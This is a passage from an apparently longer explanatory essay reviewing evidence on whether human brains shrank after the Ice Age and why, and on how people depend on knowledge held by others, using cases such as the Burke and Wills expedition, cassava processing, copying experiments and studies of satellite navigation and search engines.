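| DeSilva and colleagues | 985 skulls, including early apes | About −11% | From about 3,000 years ago |
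| Villmoare and Grabowski | Same data, averaged by century | No detectable change | Past 30,000 and 300,000 years |
| De Caro | Revised data from DeSilva and colleagues | About −50 ml for each tenfold step towards the present | Possibly from 300,000 years ago |
| *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes* | Brain scans in Massachusetts | +7% | Births from the 1930s to the 1970s |

Human brains probably did get smaller after the Ice Age. The best evidence comes from Europe, where Henneberg had thousands of skulls and used a single method, and the decline there seems too large for sampling error alone to explain. Samples from elsewhere are much smaller, and the worldwide figure of 10% is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

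The timing of the decline doesn't fit farming well. Stibel dates its start to several thousand years before farming, and DeSilva and colleagues date it to several thousand years after farming began in the first regions to adopt it. The only large drop that coincides with the arrival of farming, between Europe's last foragers and first farmers, is based on 35 skulls and may reflect immigration. Australians seem to have lost as much brain volume as Europeans without taking up farming. If the Australian figures are right, farming can't be the general cause, though it may have contributed in some places.

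A better test would compare regions that took up farming at different times. Researchers would need dozens of skulls from each region for every few centuries before and after farming began, all scanned the same way. Ancient DNA could identify each person's sex and show whether newcomers had replaced the earlier population. If farming shrank brains, the decline should begin later where farming arrived later.

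## Did reliance on shared knowledge shrink the brain?

If human brains did get smaller, and if the change was genetic, the cause could have been extremely weak. Suppose average brain size fell by 100 ml in 10,000 years, or 400 generations of 25 years:

100 ml ÷ 400 = 0.25 ml per generation

People's brain sizes typically differ from the average by about 120 ml (the standard deviation), so the change in each generation was about 0.2% of that.

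Genes explain about 90% of this variation, according to most of the twin studies Hawks reviewed. To lower the average by 0.25 ml, parents' brains would need to be only 0.28 ml smaller, on average, than those of their whole generation. That would happen if people with brains 120 ml below average had about 0.2% more children than average, or 431 for every 430. Nobody would notice such a small advantage in a living population, and many things could produce it.

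At this pace, five generations of selection would change the average by about 1 ml. Even if brains lost 160 ml in only 3,000 years, as DeSilva and colleagues' steeper estimate implies, the change over five generations would be about 7 ml. Natural selection is therefore far too slow to shrink people's brains noticeably in the first century of living with AI. Childhood conditions can change brain size much faster. In Massachusetts, average brain size rose by 87 ml within 40 years, probably because children grew up in better conditions.

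Brain size can also change by chance, because some people happen to have more children than others. The typical size of this random change is:

√(genetic variance × generations ÷ number of parents)

With 10,000 parents in each generation, chance alone would typically move average brain size by about 23 ml in either direction over 400 generations, or by about 72 ml with 1,000 parents. Hawks therefore considers chance a very unlikely explanation in Europe and China, where farming populations were large and growing. He is less sure about Africa and Australia, where past population sizes are harder to estimate.

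Chance should also have enlarged brains about as often as it shrank them. *Human brains have shrunk* mentions a 1979 study by Andrzej Wierciński, who compared skull measurements from 20 populations on four continents and found a reduction in 17. If each population had been equally likely to change in either direction, the probability of a reduction in at least 17 would have been only about 0.1%.

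### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have proposed several causes that would have shrunk the brain. One is self-domestication, the idea that people made themselves tamer over many generations by killing or driving out the most violent among them. Another is relaxed selection, the idea that a large brain stopped making much difference to survival. The table shows when, where and in whom brains should have shrunk most if each cause was the main one.

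| Proposed cause | When | Where | Which sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller bodies | As bodies shrank, from about 50,000 years ago | Where bodies shrank most | Whichever lost more body size |
| Warmer climate | Around the end of the Ice Age | Where temperatures rose most | Both |
| Poorer diet and disease | After farming arrived | Farming regions | Both, if parents fed sons and daughters alike |
| Self-domestication | From 300,000 or 80,000 years ago | Everywhere | Men |
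| Relaxed selection | As life became safer | Large, settled societies | Both |
| Shared knowledge | As specialists, cities and writing spread | Large, connected societies | Whichever specialised more |

The best data on both sexes come from Henneberg's European skulls. Between the first farmers and modern times, men's average cranial capacity fell by 7% and women's fell by 12%, from 1,373 to 1,210 ml. None of the proposed causes clearly predicts a larger fall in women. Self-domestication predicts a larger fall in men, because men commit most of the violence. But the sex of old skulls is often uncertain, so the difference is weak evidence against any cause.

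Comparing regions is a better test. Australian foragers had no cities, writing or full-time specialists, yet the few skulls available suggest that their brains shrank about as much as Europeans' did. If so, either the main cause affected foragers as well as farmers, or Australia had a separate cause.

### Smaller bodies and a warmer climate

Smaller bodies could have affected both foragers and farmers. The palaeoanthropologist Christopher Stringer, in *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, attributes some of the decline to body size, because a smaller body needs less nervous system to run it. Smaller women also tend to have narrower pelvises, which could make giving birth to a baby with a large head more dangerous.

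But height and brain size did not change together in Europe. Men's average height fell from 174 cm in the late Ice Age to 165 cm in the Mesolithic. By Hawks's estimate of 9.5 ml of brain for each centimetre of height, their brains should have shrunk by about 86 ml, but their average brain size rose. In southern Africa, foragers' thigh bones became shorter and then longer again, with no net change over a period in which their skulls seem to have shrunk.

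Body size might explain more of the loss of brain volume in Australia. Ice Age Australians were heavily built, and their descendants would have to be about 13 cm shorter to account for the loss. Hawks calls such a change extreme but biologically possible, though too few skeletons survive to check whether it happened.

Climate also affected people everywhere. Beals and colleagues proposed that heads became rounder as humans moved into cold regions. A rounder head loses heat more slowly because it has less surface for its volume, and it also has more room for a brain. The advantage of retaining heat would have weakened when the Ice Age ended.

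In *Climate Change Influences Brain Size in Humans*, Stibel compared skulls with records of temperature, humidity and rainfall, and found that brains were smaller on average in warmer periods. But the 50,000 years the study covers contain only one large and lasting warming, at the end of the Ice Age. Anything else that changed around then, such as diet or population, would also correlate with brain size.

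Evidence from the past million years gives less support to climate as an explanation for smaller brains. Andrea Manica and colleagues at the University of Cambridge found that temperature was the main influence on human body size over that period, according to Neuroscience News' *Climate Changed the Size of Our Bodies*. But the environment had much less influence on brain size, their colleague Manuel Will explains in Archaeology's *Scientists Investigate Climate’s Impact on Human Evolution*.

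Most of the warming was over by about 8,000 years ago, but European men's brains shrank by more than 100 ml after that. A warmer climate could have started the decline, which would fit both Stibel's early date and the Australian skulls, but something else must have continued it in Europe.

### Poorer diet and disease

Early farmers' diet, which was low in protein and sometimes in vitamins, could have reduced brain size in two ways. Hungry or sick children might not have grown brains as large as their genes allowed. Over many generations, selection might have favoured people with smaller brains, which need less food.

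Disease could also have favoured smaller brains, because fighting infections takes energy that the brain could otherwise use. *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size* mentions Gerald Crabtree's version of this idea, in which people's immune defences improved but their intelligence declined as a result. Critics objected that his version relied on flawed assumptions.

Poor childhood growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because brains should then have recovered when health did. Europeans eventually regained their height, but their brains kept getting smaller. Hawks also points out that a child's brain reaches 90% of its adult size very early, so later hunger should affect brain size less than height. Selection for brains that use less energy is harder to rule out, because the genetic change would remain after diets improved.

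Neither version explains the decline in Australia, where nobody depended on cereals. Foragers also had hungry seasons and diseases, but there is no obvious reason why these would have worsened after the Ice Age. Poor diets may therefore have contributed to the decline among farmers without being its general cause.

### Tamer people and easier lives

Domesticated animals are the main evidence for self-domestication. Dogs, sheep, pigs, horses, llamas and guinea pigs all have smaller brains than their wild ancestors. Types of cattle that have more contact with people also have smaller brains. If people who controlled their tempers had more children than others, human brains might have shrunk in the same way.

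Self-domestication would explain why foragers' brains shrank, because a small band can kill or expel a violent member without police or courts. But the proposed dates for it are too early. Richard Wrangham, a leading supporter of the idea, thinks self-domestication began with our species about 300,000 years ago, while Brian Hare and Vanessa Woods put it at around 80,000. In DeSilva and colleagues' revised data, brain size shows no consistent trend before the Holocene. Supporters would have to explain why a change in temperament had so little effect on brain size for so long.

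The comparison with animals is also ambiguous. Farmers choose tame animals, but they also feed and protect them. An animal that no longer has to find food or escape predators may do well with a smaller brain, whatever its temperament.

The anthropologist Colin Groves suggested that people benefited from dogs in a similar way. Dogs can smell and hear what humans cannot, so people who lived with them might have needed less brain tissue for their own senses. People domesticated dogs more than 20,000 years ago, long before the date DeSilva and colleagues give for the decline. Dogs reached Australia much later and did not reach Tasmania until Europeans did, so Tasmanian skulls would be a good test of the idea.

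Relaxed selection could also make brains smaller, but only if large brains still have a disadvantage. Suppose a bigger brain once helped people avoid starvation, and a village grain store later made it less useful. The bigger brain would still use as much energy as before, so selection would now favour a smaller one. If large brains no longer had any disadvantage, brain size would change only through chance and new mutations, probably slowly.

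Australian foragers still had to find water, track animals and remember which plants were poisonous, so it is unclear why a large brain would have become less useful to them. Relaxed selection is also an incomplete explanation without an account of what made life easier, and shared knowledge is one possibility.

### The case for shared knowledge

DeSilva, the biologist James Traniello and colleagues argue in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size* that individuals needed less brainpower as groups came to store knowledge and make decisions together. They estimate that the world's population grew from about five million when farming began to more than 100 million by 3,000 years ago. Larger groups could divide up their knowledge, and from about 5,000 years ago they could also write it down. Groups can sometimes make more accurate judgements than any of their members. Relying on the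 group may have let people manage with smaller brains, which use less energy.

*Shrunken Social Brains?* describes a computer simulation that provides some support for the idea that reliance on shared knowledge shrank the brain. Simulated individuals that had small brains but interacted with each other performed about as well as solitary individuals with larger brains. This makes the explanation possible, but it doesn't show that human brains evolved this way.

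Henrich gives a similar account, with more emphasis on specialists. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), that people need a way to trade before they can specialise, so that a potter can count on getting food. Once people specialise, each person may not need as large a brain, and the society becomes more like a "superorganism", a group that functions as a single organism.

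Henrich has a better-documented parallel in digestion. Camels that escaped from a failed European expedition in Australia did well in the desert, partly because they could digest toxic plants. Humans are worse than even chimpanzees at breaking down plant poisons, because people have long removed them by soaking, rinsing and cooking their food. Bodies can therefore lose an ability that culture has made unnecessary. But people have cooked for far longer than they have had full-time specialists, so evolution had more time to act on digestion.

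Chinese skulls fit the theory fairly well. *Human brains have shrunk* cites a study which found that skulls shrank at an increasing rate after about 3,500 years ago, around the time that writing and large states appeared in China. Another study, of 718 men's skulls, found that the volume calculated from their measurements fell by 7.2% between the Bronze Age and today.

Nubia does not fit the idea that reliance on shared knowledge shrank the brain. Skulls from there show no clear decline in size, even though Nubians had cities and eventually their own script during the period when DeSilva and colleagues think brains shrank.

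Australia is an even bigger problem for this hypothesis. Villmoare and Grabowski point out that DeSilva and colleagues' original data include Australian foragers among the recent people whose brains are supposed to have shrunk because of writing and cities.

DeSilva and colleagues reply that foragers have complex social networks too. Henrich's account of Australian history could support this. He told Patel that about 6,000 years ago a group from northern Australia began to spread across seven-eighths of the continent. Its marriage rules and ceremonies linked distant communities, which met for months at a time and exchanged knowledge. Australians may therefore have gained more people to learn from without taking up farming.

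This reply preserves the theory but makes it much harder to test. If social networks were enough, brains could have shrunk at almost any time, because people in southern Africa were exchanging beads over long distances 33,000 years ago. Supporters would need to show that networks grew before brains shrank in each region. Tasmania would again be a useful test because its people were isolated. If wider networks caused the decline, Tasmanians should have kept larger brains than people on the mainland, whereas a warmer climate should have affected both groups.

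DeSilva and colleagues also rule out smaller bodies, diet and self-domestication, largely because those changes began long before 3,000 years ago, when they think brains shrank. Villmoare and Grabowski's reanalysis undermines that date, which greatly weakens this part of the argument. Shared knowledge may have helped to shrink brains in some large farming societies, but the skulls provide little reason to prefer it to the other explanations there. If Australian brains really shrank as much as European ones, shared knowledge is unlikely to be the general cause.

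### What happens to the brains of ants

Researchers can use ants to study how social life affects brains, because the more than 14,000 known species have colonies of very different sizes. Some species have a division of labour, and some grow their own food. Henrich told Patel that when ants develop specialised castes, their individual brains shrink, but the research is much more mixed.

The best evidence for Henrich's claim comes from ants that grow fungus for food. Among species whose workers are all about the same size, those with larger colonies have smaller brains. This resembles the proposed effect of farming on humans, but all of these ants farm, so the comparison shows an effect of colony size and not of farming itself.

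Other comparisons found the reverse. In one study of several ant species, workers from species with larger colonies had larger brains. Another study compared weaver ants with a species of garden ant whose workers are about the same size. Weaver ants live in much larger colonies, divide their labour more and build nests together by joining leaves. They also have larger mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain that handle learning and memory. This tissue uses less energy in weaver ants, so their brains may have become more efficient without becoming smaller.

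The effects of specialisation vary too. In the leafcutter ant *Atta cephalotes*, medium-sized workers do the most varied and difficult work and have disproportionately large mushroom bodies. This suggests that narrower work needs less brain tissue. But in another kind of ant, workers in larger colonies were more specialised and had relatively larger mushroom bodies. Among mole-rats, some of which live in colonies much like those of ants, researchers have found no clear relationship between social life and brain size.

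DeSilva and colleagues acknowledge these conflicts and doubt that any single rule applies to all social animals. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* also calls the evidence equivocal and notes that social bees sometimes have larger brains.

The same paper describes a difference between ants and people that matters more than these conflicting results. Worker ants are usually sterile, so selection favours intelligence in workers only if it helps the colony reproduce. If a colony does just as well with small-brained workers and spends less food on them, selection favours smaller brains. A human potter can have children, so selection can favour a larger brain that helps the potter outdo a neighbouring potter, even when the village would do just as well without it.

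Shared knowledge could enlarge human brains as well as shrink them. A reader gains more from a good memory when there are more books, and a person in a city has more relationships to keep track of than one in a small band. Henrich's work on the collective brain allows for this, because a larger brain is more useful to someone who can copy knowledgeable neighbours. The ant evidence shows that a division of labour can go with smaller brains, but it doesn't establish which effect should be stronger in humans.

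### Did people become less intelligent?

Henrich told Patel that as brains shrank, "we've actually been getting dumber", with fewer neurons and less computing power. He also said that brain size and IQ have a correlation of only about 0.24. Taking that figure at face value, it is possible to estimate how much a smaller brain would matter. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so a loss of 100 ml would predict:

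0.24 × (100 ÷ 120) × 15 = 3 points

Even this small estimated loss depends on the assumption that brain size causes the difference in scores. Good childhood nutrition, for example, could increase both. The estimate also applies a relationship found among living people to people who lived thousands of years apart and grew up in very different conditions.

Other comparisons suggest that brain size is a poor measure of ability. Men have much larger brains than women on average, but similar average IQ scores. Neanderthals had about the same average brain volume as Ice Age humans. *Human brains have shrunk* estimates that Albert Einstein's brain corresponded to a skull volume of about 1,291 ml, slightly below the modern average in its data.

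Smaller brains might have some advantages. Hawks notes that signals have less distance to travel in them. Some brain regions could also have shrunk more than others. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities*, like Henneberg, points out that culture advanced as brains got smaller. But technology can advance because more people share ideas, so cultural progress doesn't show that individuals stayed equally able.

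IQ scores rose during the 20th century, a trend called the Flynn effect. According to Henrich, an average person from 1900 would score about 70 by today's standards, where the average is 100. This 30-point difference is ten times the loss expected from smaller brains, and it appeared within a few generations.

Henrich thinks IQ tests measure the abilities that help people do well in modern institutions such as schools, and more schooling raises scores. So a low score by today's standards doesn't mean that people in 1900 were intellectually disabled. His group studies herders in northern Namibia, who need to cross open country without getting lost, an ability that an IQ test could miss altogether. Rising scores show how much upbringing matters, but not whether Ice Age foragers were better or worse at thinking in general.

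### Evidence from ancient DNA

If shared knowledge had made intelligence less useful, genetic variants that favour it might have become rarer. The geneticist David Reich's laboratory at Harvard has tested something close to this. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. They calculated polygenic scores, which Marciniak and colleagues had used for height, for hundreds of traits. The test had three steps:

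1. They took variants associated with a trait, such as years of schooling, from studies of living people.
2. They used these variants to calculate a score for each ancient person.
3. They tested whether scores changed over time by more than ancestry, migration and chance could explain.

Genetic scores for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, those for household income by 1.12, and those for years of schooling by 0.63. These figures measure change in the genetic scores, so they don't show that intelligence itself rose by that much. Most of the increase happened before about 2,000 years ago, while farming, cities and writing were spreading through the region.

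The third step matters because migration can look like natural selection. If tall people move into a region, the average score for height rises even if being tall doesn't help anyone have children. Height appeared to have changed enormously before Akbari and colleagues corrected for ancestry, but showed no significant change afterward.

They checked the result for schooling in two other ways. First, they used genetic effects measured in East Asians, whose differences in ancestry are unrelated to the history of Europe, and found the same trend. Second, they used studies that compare members of the same family, which largely removes differences in ancestry. They found the trend again, but the evidence was weaker because these studies were smaller.

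It is harder to say what selection was favouring. Schools did not exist for most of the period, so a score for schooling must reflect something else that was useful. Discussing an earlier version of the work with Patel, Henrich suggested that people might do well at school because they can persist and sit still for a long time. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from the rest. They found that both parts rose but could not tell which rose more.

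The same variants also overlap with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. Selection might have favoured a healthier metabolism and raised the scores for schooling as a side effect. In Iceland, however, selection over the past century has lowered the genetic score for schooling.

Polygenic scores have more general limits. Bird (2025), in *Not so Fst*, warns that the estimated genetic effects used to calculate them are slightly biased and partly reflect things other than genes. The scores are also less accurate for people who are genetically further from those in the original studies. Both problems are especially serious for schooling and cognitive performance. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) defends such scores as measures of real genetic effects but acknowledges that their interpretation remains contested.

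Even with these limits, the results count against the idea that farming and cities made West Eurasians genetically less intelligent. If people had come to need less intelligence, variants associated with higher test scores today should have become less common, but they became more common. However, the study didn't cover other regions, such as Australia and China.

Akbari and colleagues also tested a score for brain volume and found no sign of selection in either direction. This might seem to contradict the skulls, but the test could easily have missed a real decline. Suppose the score captures 5% of the variation in brain size. It would then have a standard deviation of about 27 ml. With a genetic variance of 12,960, or 90% of 120², a genetic decline of 100 ml would change the score by:

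100 × 27 ÷ 12,960 = 0.2 standard deviations

For most of the traits that Akbari and colleagues describe in detail, the margin of error was about 0.25 standard deviations either way. Their test could therefore miss a genetic decline as large as the one measured in skulls. A more accurate score for brain volume, applied to the same ancient people, could show whether brains shrank because of selection or childhood conditions.

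## How much does a person depend on what others know?

People can come to depend on others without becoming any less intelligent. A healthy, clever adult may starve in an unfamiliar place where the locals eat well, because the newcomer lacks their knowledge.

Dependence can mean that a person doesn't know how to do something, that they couldn't learn it in time, or that they can't refuse whoever does it for them. Most evidence from before AI is about people not knowing how to do things, while the main fear about gradual disempowerment is that people won't be able to refuse.

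### Burke, Wills and the nardoo plant

In August 1860 an expedition left Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. It took 27 camels, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, and its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, had no experience of exploration. In February 1861 Burke, William Wills, John King and Charles Gray got close to the north coast. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached their depot at Cooper Creek, in the desert, about nine hours after the men waiting there had given up and left. They tried to walk on to South Australia, couldn't find water and returned to the creek.

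The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a small fern with leaves like clover. Its hard spore cases lie on the dry mud after the plants die, so people could gather them during droughts. Wills ate until he was full, but he didn't know which plant the cakes came from. On 10 May he went looking for nardoo trees and, according to his journal on Project Gutenberg, was puzzled to find none. A week later King noticed the spore cases on the ground, and the men thought they could now support themselves.

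They pounded nardoo with a stone from an empty shelter, and by late June they were eating four to five pounds (about 2 kg) a day between them. They still grew weaker. "I cannot understand this nardoo at all", Wills wrote on 20 June. He and Burke died around the end of the month.

Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1. People who lack this vitamin develop beriberi, which weakens the legs and damages the nerves. Philip Clarke explains in a chapter reprinted in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023) that the Yandruwandha made nardoo safe by pounding, rinsing and baking it. The explorers' mistake is less clear. The museum says they ate the plant raw, but King described boiling it and Wills mentioned nardoo porridge. Wills also wrote that his hosts served him raw nardoo flour mixed with water, which they seemed to consider a delicacy.

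Nardoo was probably not the only cause of the men's deaths. They were already exhausted, had lost most of their clothes in a fire and had little else to eat. The Centre for Plant Biodiversity Research's *Marsilea drummondii* says only that nardoo worsened their decline, and notes that its thiaminase reaches extreme levels under certain seasonal conditions.

The explorers might have learned to prepare nardoo properly. A few months earlier, two other members of the expedition had got lost, and an Aboriginal guide called Dick took them to local people. The two lived for weeks on small amounts of nardoo flour until Dick returned with help. But Burke was wary of the Yandruwandha. When a group brought cooked fish one night, he knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to shoot, though the explorers then ate the fish. He feared that if he was too friendly, the Yandruwandha would always be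 at his camp.

After the other two died, King followed the Yandruwandha. They fed him, but after four days they signalled that he should go elsewhere. King pretended not to understand. He shot crows for them and treated a woman's sore arm, and she and her husband began to give him nardoo every morning and night. The group looked after him until rescuers arrived in September, although he never fully recovered. His hosts could easily have managed without his help, so he survived largely because they were kind to him.

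Henrich tells a similar story about 27 Americans who tried to cross Panama in 1854. They couldn't catch fish after their hook broke, repeatedly poisoned themselves with wild food, and lost six men in a forest where the local Cuna people lived well. Such stories show that intelligence and motivation can't quickly replace local knowledge. But the stories aren't a fair sample of expeditions, because explorers who managed to feed themselves make less memorable examples.

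### How to make cassava safe

Like the Yandruwandha, other peoples have relied on plants that could harm them. Cassava, also called manioc, is a starchy root that people in Amazonia probably domesticated more than 8,000 years ago. Its bitter varieties grow well in poor soil, partly because they release cyanide when an animal bites into them.

Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. The work takes about a quarter of their day, Henrich writes in a chapter of his 2015 book reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*

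The order of the steps in preparing cassava matters because its cells store the poison apart from the enzyme that releases cyanide from it. Grating mixes the two, and the cyanide then washes out or evaporates. Boiling a whole root destroys the enzyme before the two mix, so the poison stays in the food and gut bacteria can break it down later. *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems* (McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues, 2010) reports that Amazonian methods typically remove 97–99% of the poison.

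A cook can make safe bread without knowing any of this. Henrich uses the term "causal opacity" for practices that work although their users don't know why. Cassava is a good example because boiling removes much of the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, but the remaining poison may take years to do harm. Henrich imagines a mother who decides the work is meant to improve the taste and drops the steps that seem unnecessary. She has more time for her children, but they become ill years later, and nobody connects the illness with her cooking.

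Henrich concludes that evolution favoured people who trusted tradition over their own judgement. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, offer a simpler explanation. Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each step, told them that the final wait gave the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people preferred. The cook therefore has an ordinary reason to wait, and waiting takes little effort. Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may like the taste only because they grew up with it.

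Their objection weakens the case for blind trust, but the practice is still causally opaque. A woman who waits two days for better bread doesn't know that she is also protecting her family from cyanide. McKey and colleagues mention a survey in Nigeria that estimated that more than 90% of farmers didn't consider cassava poisonous. The farmers' usual way of preparing it removes the poison well, so they had little reason to find out.

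### Cassava without the method

Cassava reached Africa about 400 years ago. McKey and colleagues think the knowledge of how to prepare it probably did not arrive intact, and that poisoning may have been widespread at first. Henrich told Patel that Africans immediately began to eat badly processed cassava and developed goitre, a swelling of the neck. Henrich's account is plausible, but McKey and colleagues infer the early poisonings largely from what happens in places where cassava is new today.

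African farmers lacked important knowledge about cassava for a time, but they later developed their own methods, some quite different from Amazonian ones and often just as effective. They also found new advantages in the poison. Women farmers told researchers they preferred bitter cassava partly because thieves don't want a root that takes days of work to make edible.

Cassava still poisons people in Africa. Too much cyanide from cassava and too little protein cause konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses the legs. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) reports 6,788 cases in published papers up to 2009 and cites an unofficial estimate of at least 100,000 in 2000. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that in the Democratic Republic of Congo, even children without konzo do worse on cognitive tests if they live in areas where it is common.

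Many of the people at risk know how to prepare cassava. In Kahemba, a district in the south-west of the country, women soak the roots for three or four nights, then dry them in the sun. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that they often shorten this process during droughts or when trade is intense. Hans Rosling, a doctor who investigated an outbreak in Mozambique in 1981, described a similar case in a passage that a reader posted under Mercier and Morin's article. The harvest had failed and the government was paying high prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field, although everyone knew cassava needed three days of processing.

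Drought makes this worse because it raises the amount of poison in the roots. In northern Mozambique, flour contained about 40 parts per million of cyanide in a normal year and 100 to 200 in a drought year. The World Health Organization recommends no more than 10. Coastal villages largely escaped the 1981 outbreak, probably because they ate fish, whose protein helps the body dispose of cyanide. McKey and colleagues conclude that farmers today mostly lack choices, not knowledge.

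People also adopt a safer method more readily when they can see the danger. Health workers have taught women to wet cassava flour and spread it out for a few hours so that the cyanide escapes. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where new cases of konzo appear every year, 68–94% of households adopted the method. In two villages in Mozambique, where cases are rare in years of normal rain, only 30–40% did, according to *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*.

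### Copying without understanding

Experiments suggest that people are unusually good at learning from others, even as young children. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause. When the task was to use a stick to get a reward, chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 23% for the children.

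The largest difference was in social learning. After an adult demonstrated how to solve a problem, most of the children copied the solution and most of the apes did not. The adult was human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Still, the children's larger brains gave them little advantage when they had to work things out alone.

Children also copy steps that do nothing. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed children and young chimpanzees how to get a reward from a box, and included some useless actions. When the box was transparent and the useless actions could be seen to have no effect, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children kept copying them. In other experiments, people copied useless steps even after the researchers told them not to. This habit wastes a little effort on a puzzle box, but it could save the life of someone learning to prepare cassava, because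 a step that seems useless may be one that removes poison.

Adults can also make something well while only partly understanding it. Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021), in *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, interviewed bow-makers among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania. The men understood some of the mechanics from using their bows. But Henrich told Patel that they had never tried other materials and didn't know how important compression was. Drawing a bow compresses the side facing the archer and stretches the other side, so a good design has to suit how the wood responds to both. The Hadza can still make excellent bows, but they might struggle to redesign them if their usual wood ran out.

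In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether a tool can improve without anyone understanding it better. They built a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each participant had five attempts to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Participants worked in 14 chains of five people, and each person after the first saw the previous person's last two arrangements of the weights and the wheel's speed with each.

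The wheels became faster along the chains, but when participants were shown pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, those at the end of a chain did no better than those at the start. A wheel is faster if its weights are close to the centre, which makes it easier to turn, and if one weight starts high up, which helps it to begin rolling. Participants often noticed only one of these effects.

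In another version, participants could also pass on a written theory. This did not improve understanding overall, because people who received a theory about one of the two effects tended to overlook the other. Even a partly correct explanation can therefore limit what the next person tries.

The wheel was much easier to improve than cassava bread, because participants learned its speed after every attempt. The experiment shows that people can improve something without understanding it when they get quick, reliable feedback. It didn't test whether they can do so when the harm takes years to appear.

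People also tend to think they understand more than they do. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked participants to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell again after they tried to answer a specific question about each device. People were much better at judging whether they knew a capital city or the plot of a film. They may overestimate their understanding of a device because they can see its parts and use it successfully.

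Henrich and Muthukrishna cite research in which Chinese and American participants thought they understood something better merely because someone else in their group understood it. People who make this mistake could underestimate how much they depend on others until those others are gone.

### Satellite navigation and search engines

A tool can also do part of a person's thinking. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use a tool or another person to do mental work they would otherwise do themselves. This saves effort, but they get less practice.

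Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) compared people who walked routes using a satellite navigator, using a paper map, or after someone had shown them the way. Those with the navigator walked further and stopped more often than the others, and afterwards drew less accurate maps than people who had been shown the route. In a study by Amir-Homayoun Javadi and colleagues (2017), participants navigated a simulation of central London in a brain scanner. The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, responded to the layout of the streets when participants chose their own way, but not when they followed instructions.

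These results show that people learn less about a route while a device guides them. It is less clear whether they also become worse at learning routes. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. Three years later they retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used it most since the first test had declined most. This is suggestive, but 13 people are far too few to establish a lasting loss.

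Adults can still learn to navigate. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire (2011) followed people training to become London taxi drivers, who have to memorise about 25,000 streets. The back of the hippocampus grew in the 39 trainees who qualified, but not in trainees who failed or in people who never trained. So someone who can't cross a city without a phone may be out of practice but still able to learn.

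The evidence on search engines is less consistent. In *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported that people are less likely to remember information they expect to be able to look up. In one experiment, participants typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who thought it would save the statements remembered fewer than those who thought it would erase them. In another, participants remembered which folder a fact was saved in better than they remembered the fact itself.

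Another experiment in the same paper tested whether difficult questions make people think of computers. After such questions, participants took longer to name the colour of words like "Google", as if the meaning had distracted them. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment with many more people and did not find the effect.

Camerer and colleagues didn't repeat the experiments on saved information, so this failed replication doesn't refute the whole "Google effect", though it is often taken to. *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information* (Schooler and Storm, 2021) found worse memory for saved facts, provided that participants had reason to trust the computer. Forgetting saved facts could be a sensible use of limited memory. None of these experiments shows that search engines make people less able to remember things when they try.

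### Knowing, learning and refusing

Someone who can't repair their car could probably take a course, and in the meantime they can choose between several garages. A biochemist with type 1 diabetes may know exactly how to make insulin and still be unable to refuse the company that sells it. The driver is in a much stronger position than the biochemist, despite knowing less.

People in a society with specialists normally lack some of the knowledge they depend on. This becomes more serious when they can't learn what they need because there isn't enough time, the teachers have died, or the skill takes decades to acquire. A whole society can reach this point even if each member is capable of learning, as happened when small populations lost skills.

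Whether people can refuse depends less on what they know than on what alternatives they have. The farmers in Mozambique knew how to process cassava, but they had nothing else to eat while they waited for it to become safe. More knowledge of chemistry would not have helped them, but a store of grain, another buyer or a few weeks' wages might have.

The three problems can lead to one another. If people stop practising a skill, fewer teachers remain and the skill becomes harder to learn. Once nobody can do the work without the provider, the provider can ask for more. But this doesn't happen automatically. Satellite navigation may leave people unable to find their way alone, yet they can still refuse a particular company's app as long as they have other apps or paper maps.

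The experiments above support only part of the argument for disempowerment. They provide good evidence that people rely on things they don't understand, and weaker evidence that tools make people less able to learn. They provide almost no evidence on whether people can refuse a provider, which depends on prices, laws, competition and force.

### Does dependence make people stronger?

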